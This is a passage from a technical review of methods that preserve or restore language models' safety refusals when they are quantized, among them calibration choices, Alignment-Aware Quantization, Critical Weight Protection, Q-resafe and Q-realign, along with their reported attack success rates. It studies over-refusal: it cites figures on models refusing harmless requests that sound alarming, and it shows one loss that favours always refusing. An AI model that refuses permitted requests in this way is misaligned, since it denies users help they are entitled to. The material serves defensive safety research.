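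The projection matters because a small adapter can't cancel the whole rounding error. If the errors in a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights are nearly random, even the best rank-16 adapter removes only about 1.6% of their squared size. The adapter can do more good by correcting the few directions on which refusals depend. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes a related repair, which projects a quantized model's adapters back into a safety-aligned subspace, and also suggests keeping the neurons most involved in safety at higher precision.

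A more thorough option is to do the safety training itself as quantization-aware training, in the format the developer will release. This lets the developer run every safety test on the weights users will receive and find refusals that fail because of rounding while there is still time to correct them.

The 32-bit copy that this training updates should come from the unquantized model. The 4-bit weights lie on the quantization grid, so if the developer started from them at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight in the running example would need about 400 steps in the same direction before its code changed.

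This kind of training takes far more memory than repairing an adapter. For a model with 7 billion weights, the 32-bit copy alone occupies 28 GB, compared with 3.5 GB for the 4-bit codes, and the optimizer needs additional memory. The training text also needs to include harmful requests paired with refusals. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training with simulated rounding on only ordinary conversations weakened the model's refusals.

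The result is also specific to one format. A model trained for INT4 with groups of 128 weights has learned to refuse with that format's rounding errors. If a user converts it to NF4 or changes the group size, the errors change, and the developer's tests no longer apply to the model the user runs.

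## Quantizing a model so that its alignment is kept

An operator who receives a finished model usually can't repeat its safety training, but can choose how to quantize it and repair the result. The simplest choice is 8 bits, since refusal rates changed little at that width in most of the tests described earlier. More elaborate methods are worth the work mainly when the 8-bit model is too large or too slow, or when the model had lost refusals before quantization.

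### Choosing the calibration text

GPTQ and AWQ usually calibrate on general text, so errors that matter only for harmful requests have little influence on how the model is quantized. The operator can increase that influence by adding harmful requests to the calibration set, each written in the deployment's prompt format and followed by the aligned model's own refusal.

A small share of harmful requests in the calibration text could have a large effect. In the earlier example, an input has a typical size of 1 on harmful requests and 0.01 on the calibration text. If harmful requests make up a tenth of the text, or about 13 samples in a set of 128, the mean square of this input rises from 0.0001 to about 0.1. An error in its weights then counts about a thousand times as much.

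GPTQ and AWQ do not train the model to imitate the calibration text, so including harmful requests in it carries little risk. Methods that do train on the text, such as AQLM and LLM-QAT, need more care, as the tests by Chen and colleagues showed.

There is little evidence on how well changing the calibration text preserves alignment. Clinical calibration text had mixed results in Twagirayezu and Mitra's medical tests. No study discussed here changes only the calibration text of GPTQ or AWQ and then measures refusals, so an operator who tries this remedy has to run that comparison.

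### Contrasting the aligned model with its base model

*Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary calibration text but changes the quantizer's objective. The method needs the aligned model, the base model from before alignment, and 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It quantizes both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harder than quantizing the weights alone.

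The method builds on OSTQuant, a quantizer that multiplies a layer's weights W by a matrix T and the layer's inputs X by the inverse of T:

W X = (W T)(T⁻¹ X).

Without rounding, this leaves the output unchanged. With rounding, a good choice of T reduces the error by spreading outliers over many values. T consists of rotations and scaling factors, and these are the only parameters that the method trains. The procedure has four steps:

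1. Run the calibration text through the aligned model and the base model, and record the probabilities that each gives to the next word.
2. At each position, select the 500 words with the highest probability in the aligned model, and the 500 words on which the two models differ most.
3. Adjust the rotations and scales to minimize the loss L = KL(aligned ‖ quantized) − α × KL(base ‖ quantized), with α = 0.75. The first term uses the first set of words and the second term uses the second set.
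4. Merge the rotations and scales into the weights, then quantize with GPTQ.

The first term pulls the quantized model towards the aligned one, and the second pushes it away from the base model. For Llama-2-7B, the optimization took about 26 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant. Wee and colleagues report that the model runs with no extra delay because the transformations become part of the weights.

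The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. All the quantized versions use 4 bits for weights and activations.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16 bits | 50.3 | 42.7 | 56.1 |
| Aligned model, 16 bits | 62.6 | 50.0 | 59.8 |
| Plain rounding | 37.5 | 35.9 | 38.3 |
| GPTQ | 36.6 | 35.7 | 38.5 |
| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 57.1 |
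| Alignment-Aware Quantization | 60.1 | 49.7 | 57.8 |

Most of the improvement over GPTQ comes from the rotations and scales, which OSTQuant also uses. The contrastive loss adds 2.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, about half of what OSTQuant had lost. It hardly changed general ability, as average accuracy on 11 other tasks was 65.5% with the contrastive loss and 65.3% with OSTQuant.

Wee and colleagues appear to have chosen α and the number of words on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same SafetyBench score they report. That score did not rise steadily with either setting; it was 58.7 at α = 0.2, 58.1 at 0.5, 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1. With the chosen settings, the gain over OSTQuant was only 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B, 0.7 for Mistral-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. These smaller gains better indicate what an operator can expect on a new model.

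SafetyBench is also a poor test of refusals, since Kharinaev and colleagues' abliterated Llama scored as well on it as the intact model. Wee and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B on harmful requests from AdvBench, and their method had the lowest attack success rate of the versions they compared. That result is more relevant to refusals than the table is, but it covers only one model.

The gains by category don't point clearly to refusals either. The paper describes them as largest for offensiveness and illegal activities, but on Llama-3.1-8B those categories gained 1.2 and 2.8 points, compared with 8.4 points for privacy and property.

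The loss can also push a model past the aligned one. Suppose a reply can begin with only two words, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. The aligned model refuses a borderline request with probability 0.6 and the base model with probability 0.4. If q is the quantized model's probability of refusing, the loss is, apart from a constant,

−0.30 × log(q) + 0.05 × log(1 − q).

The loss keeps falling as q rises from 0.6 towards 1, so it is lowest for a model that always refuses the request. The paper's appendix states that, with α = 1 and the full vocabulary, the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the aligned one, but the calculation used above shows that the loss has no minimum in that case. This fits the paper's test at α = 1, in which perplexity exceeded 69,000 for two versions of the loss with simpler word selection. The final version stayed stable, but the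 test did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Keeping critical weights in 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues protect the weights that matter most for safety and fairness by leaving them unquantized. Their method, Critical Weight Protection, needs only the aligned model and 128 examples from each of four datasets. It gives each weight a safety score:

safety score = I_safe − β × I_general.

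I is the squared gradient of a loss with respect to the weight, averaged over the examples. It estimates how strongly the loss responds to changing that weight. I_safe is computed on AdvBench, and I_general on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. A fairness score is computed the same way, using pairs of sentences in which one expresses a stereotype and the other doesn't, with Wikipedia text for comparison. The method adds the safety and fairness scores, keeps the 60% of weights with the highest totals in 16 bits, and quantizes the rest with 4-bit AWQ. β is 1 by default.

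The default saves much less memory than the name "4-bit AWQ" suggests. It keeps 60% of the weights in 16 bits and the rest in 4, so the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which is more than an 8-bit model needs. The next table adds this average to results for Llama-3.1-8B. The Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI scores are attack success rates, where lower is better, and the SafetyBench scores are accuracy.

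| Share kept in 16 bits | Bits per weight | Do-Not-Answer | HEx-PHI | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (AWQ) | 4 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 75.9 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 73.8 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 76.1 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 75.7 |
| 100% (original) | 16 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 76.5 |

The bit counts exclude scales and the record of which format each weight uses, which takes up to one more bit per weight. A matrix that mixes both formats is also awkward to run on hardware. Protecting 20% of the weights worked about as well against harmful requests as protecting 60%, so 20% is the better starting point.

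AWQ alone had not made this Llama model less safe on either set of harmful requests, so these results can't show that protection prevents a loss. Gemma-7B is a better test because AWQ did make it less safe, raising its attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer from 5.4% to 8.0%. Protection brought the rate down to 6.6%. It also restored most of what Gemma had lost on Jigsaw, a test of whether a model classifies toxic comments equally well when they mention different groups. The score was 0.487 at 16 bits, 0.412 with AWQ and 0.477 with protection.

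The largest gains are hard to explain. On MultiJail's Arabic requests, the share of safe answers for Llama-3.1-8B was 31.9% at 16 bits, 24.7% with AWQ and 89.1% with protection. In Korean, the three figures were 15.2%, 9.6% and 66.1%. Protection copies 60% of the original weights exactly, which should bring the model's safety closer to the original's rather than far above it. Rounding errors in the other weights might have strengthened refusals, as they strengthened the panda preference. A difference in prompts or software could also have contributed. On ordinary instructions, the protected model's answers beat a reference model's 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the 16-bit original, so it had not simply stopped answering.

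Another test applied the method to GPTQ on Qwen2.5-7B. SafetyBench accuracy rose from 78.1% to 80.7%, and attack success on HEx-PHI fell from 15.0% to 13.7%, a difference of 4 requests out of 300.

### Repairing refusals after quantization

Chen and colleagues repair a model that has already been through quantization. Their method, Q-resafe, trains the quantized model to answer more like the 16-bit one:

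1. Give the same prompts to the 16-bit model and the quantized model.
2. Label each 16-bit answer as preferred and each quantized answer as rejected, without any human judgement.
3. Score each weight by the size of the weight times its gradient, a measure known as SNIP, and select the top 60%.
4. Train adapters on the pairs with DPO, updating only the selected part, and repeat the selection every 1,000 steps.
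5. Quantize the adapters' product and add it to the quantized weights.

The next table shows how the share of updated weights affected a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat. The repair used one pass through UltraChat, the set of ordinary conversations. MT-Bench rates conversation quality from 1 to 10.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.2 | none | 6.4 |
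| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Q-resafe's repair was effective, but selecting weights mainly saved time. MT-Bench scores rose as Chen and colleagues updated more weights, although they argue that leaving most weights alone protects the model's usefulness. In another test, ordinary DPO without selection gave almost the same attack success rates as Q-resafe (1.5% and 1.6% after LLM-QAT, and 2.4% for both after QLoRA). DPO took 9.6 and 3.8 GPU hours respectively, compared with 1.2 for Q-resafe.

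The test may be weak evidence of damage from rounding. The starting rate of 42.2% is almost the same as that of the earlier QLoRA model, whose loss probably came mostly from its training text. The repaired model also scored higher on MT-Bench than the 16-bit original, which scored 6.65, so the repair did more than undo the effects of rounding.

For AWQ, the paper uses a version of the method that skips the training, keeps the selected weights in 16 bits and quantizes the others. In the test with varied sampling settings, this version cut AWQ's highest attack success rate from 42.4% to 25.0%, about the same as the 16-bit model's. But it keeps 60% of the weights in 16 bits by default, so this "4-bit" model again averages 11.2 bits per weight.

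Wee and colleagues object that Q-resafe needs an additional dataset and mixed precision. The first objection is fair but minor, because the models generate the answers themselves and ordinary prompts were enough in the main test. The second clearly applies to the AWQ version and may apply to the trained version too. In the running example, if the added update shares the quantized model's step of 0.008, rounding removes any entry smaller than 0.004. If the update has its own finer scale, more of it survives, but the operator may need to store a second set of codes.

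The choice of score could matter when training in bf16 has changed only the smallest weights. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight, so a weight of 0.002 scores a tenth as much as a weight of 0.02 with the same gradient. SNIP could therefore fail to protect the weights that hold the update. The squared gradient used by Al Hakim and colleagues doesn't have this bias.

They compared the two scores on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the weights each score selected in 16 bits. SNIP gave lower attack success on Do-Not-Answer at every share of weights they tried (3.4% to 4.0%, versus 4.3% to 5.1%). Their own score gave lower attack success on HEx-PHI (6.7% to 7.3%, versus 8.0% to 9.3%). Neither score is clearly better for safety, and the comparison did not include a model known to have frozen weights.

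### Restoring refusals that fine-tuning weakened

Fine-tuning an aligned model for a particular task can weaken its refusals even before quantization. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to restore them. The method requires the aligned model from before fine-tuning but not the unaligned base model.

The operator first trains a simple linear classifier for each layer of the aligned model to distinguish the activations produced by harmful prompts from those produced by harmless ones. This uses 500 prompts of each kind and takes about ten minutes on a CPU for a 7-billion-parameter model. The operator can reuse the classifiers for every model fine-tuned from the same original model.

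The second stage quantizes the fine-tuned model with 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. It builds on OmniQuant, a quantizer that learns scaling factors and limits for clipping large weights. On harmless prompts, the loss penalizes any change in a layer's output. On harmful prompts, it is

λ × log(1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the quantized activation, w and b are the classifier's parameters, and λ sets the strength. This loss falls as the activation moves further onto the harmful side of the boundary, where the aligned model's refusals begin.

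Scaling alone would not change the model's output, so any restored refusals must come from clipping and rounding error. In effect, Tan and colleagues search for errors that strengthen refusals.

Their main tests used 8 bits for weights and activations. They fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, with a tenth of the data replaced by harmful examples. The share of harmful answers to AdvBench requests then fell from 44.2% to 8.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The best competing defence left 15.0%, 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively.

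The method is weaker at 4 bits, as the table for Llama-2-7B-Chat shows.

| Weights and activations | Harmful answers | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, before the repair | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| 8-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 8.7 | 47.8 |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 13.6 | 45.4 |
| 4-bit weights, 4-bit activations | 2.9 | 28.4 |

The 2.9% in the last row is misleading because the model's answers had become less coherent and its MMLU score was close to the 25% that guessing would give. The same happened when Tan and colleagues calibrated on harmful prompts alone, because nothing then preserved the model's other abilities. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, harmful answers rose to 15.8% and MMLU hardly changed, so the team settled on three harmful prompts for every harmless one.

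Q-realign needs much less memory than the other methods that involve training. It works on one layer at a time and used 7.0 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 28.3 GB for fine-tuning the model with adapters. The repair took 1.4 hours on an A6000 GPU and about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer card.

### What each method needs

The table compares the methods at their default settings. All of them need the model that the operator wants to deploy, in 16 bits.

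| Method | Data | Additional model | Bits per weight | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety text in GPTQ or AWQ | Harmful requests with refusals | None | 4 | Not tested |
| Alignment-Aware Quantization | 128 samples of general text | Unaligned base model | 4 | 26 minutes, A100 |
| Critical Weight Protection | 128 examples from each of four datasets | None | 11.2 | Not given |
| Q-resafe, trained version | Prompts, with answers from both models | None | 4, or more if the update has its own scale | 1.2 GPU hours |
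| Q-realign | 200 prompts, and 1,000 for the classifiers | Aligned model from before fine-tuning | 8 | 40 minutes, RTX 4090 |

Developers of open models often publish the base model, but a company that receives a customized model from a supplier may get only the final weights, which rules out methods that need the base model. Critical Weight Protection and Q-resafe would still work, but both need gradients for large parts of the model, so they take more memory than quantization alone. Q-resafe's adapters can also be large. At the rank of 2,048 given in the paper's main text, the two adapter matrices for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix contain as many numbers as the matrix itself.

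The methods also differ in how fast the final model runs. Alignment-Aware Quantization and Q-realign quantize activations as well as weights, which can speed up the arithmetic by letting the hardware multiply in 4 or 8 bits. Methods that quantize only the weights mainly save memory and the time spent reading from it.

### Erasure or disturbance

None of the four papers compares the stored weights of the quantized aligned and base models, so their results don't show whether rounding erased an update. Erasure clearly doesn't explain some of the failures. Plain rounding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score to 37.5%, well below the base model's 50.3%. Erasing the alignment update would only have returned the score to the base model's level, so rounding must have damaged the model more generally. The 37.5% is close to the 35.8% that Al Hakim and colleagues measured for their broken Gemma model.

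Alignment-Aware Quantization appears designed mainly to prevent disturbance, because its loss compares the outputs of whole models. Its rotations should also help against erasure. A rotation replaces each weight with a mixture of many weights from the same row. If training changed only weights near zero, the rotation spreads the update over all the new weights, so the changes are no longer confined to the zero cell. Rotation also moves weights off any earlier FP8 or INT4 grid. Under the dither lemma, the expected ρ should then be close to 1. Any quantizer that rotates the weights should have this advantage, with or without the contrastive loss, but no one has yet measured ρ to check.

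Critical Weight Protection prevents both failures in the weights it leaves unquantized, since those weights retain their updates and have no rounding error. The other weights can still lose their updates, and their rounding errors still affect the model's behaviour. Adding safety text to GPTQ's calibration set could reduce both failures somewhat, because GPTQ adjusts later weights to preserve the aligned model's outputs on that text.

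Q-resafe can repair either failure after quantization, because it trains a new update instead of preserving the old one. Q-realign addresses a different problem, in which fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals before any rounding. If the measured ρ is low because the model was released in FP8, Delta-Aware Quantization addresses the cause more directly than any of these methods.

All four papers study safety or fairness, and none tests unlearning. The contrastive loss could in principle push a quantized model away from the version that existed before unlearning. Doing so would require that earlier version and some of the unlearned text for calibration, but an operator who receives an unlearned model should normally have neither.

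### Tests on new requests and harmless ones

A method can look more effective than it is if its tests use requests similar to those it was tuned on. Q-realign largely avoids this problem, since its harmful calibration prompts come from BeaverTails and its test requests come from AdvBench. Al Hakim and colleagues scored weights on English requests from AdvBench and tested on three other collections, one of them partly in Korean and Arabic. Q-resafe's repair with UltraChat also used prompts unlike the test requests. The test was less independent when the starting model had been trained on harmful examples from AdvBench.

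None of the four papers reports how often the quantized model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. They test usefulness with exam questions, ordinary instructions and conversations, which a model can handle well while still refusing such requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured these refusals in models that had not been quantized. Safety training by supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B on one set of harmful requests from 65.5% to 34.3%, but raised refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming wording, from 6.0% to 59.6%. A model can resist attacks without refusing many harmless requests, as Gemma-2-9B did after training on examples with added reasoning. Its attack success rate was 7.9%, and it refused only 0.8% of the XSTest requests.

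The risk of excessive refusal probably differs between the methods. The contrastive loss can favour more refusals than the aligned model gives. Q-realign pushes activations towards refusal, and most of the harmless examples it uses are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. Q-resafe always labels the 16-bit model's response as the preferred one, so if its prompts include harmless questions that the 16-bit model answers and the quantized model refuses, it trains the quantized model to answer them.

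An operator can limit all these risks by keeping the plainly quantized model as a fallback. *When PTQ Calibration Helps or Hurts* (2026) tested this kind of fallback on text embedders, models that turn text into vectors for search. Learned calibration improved some of them and damaged others, especially when it was too strong. A validation rule fixed in advance rejected every damaging update on six calibration sets, but also rejected some useful ones. For a chat model, the rule would need two sets of requests not used in calibration, one of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that sound alarming. The operator would deploy the calibrated version only if, on both sets, its answers were closer to the 16-bit model's than the plainly quantized version's were.
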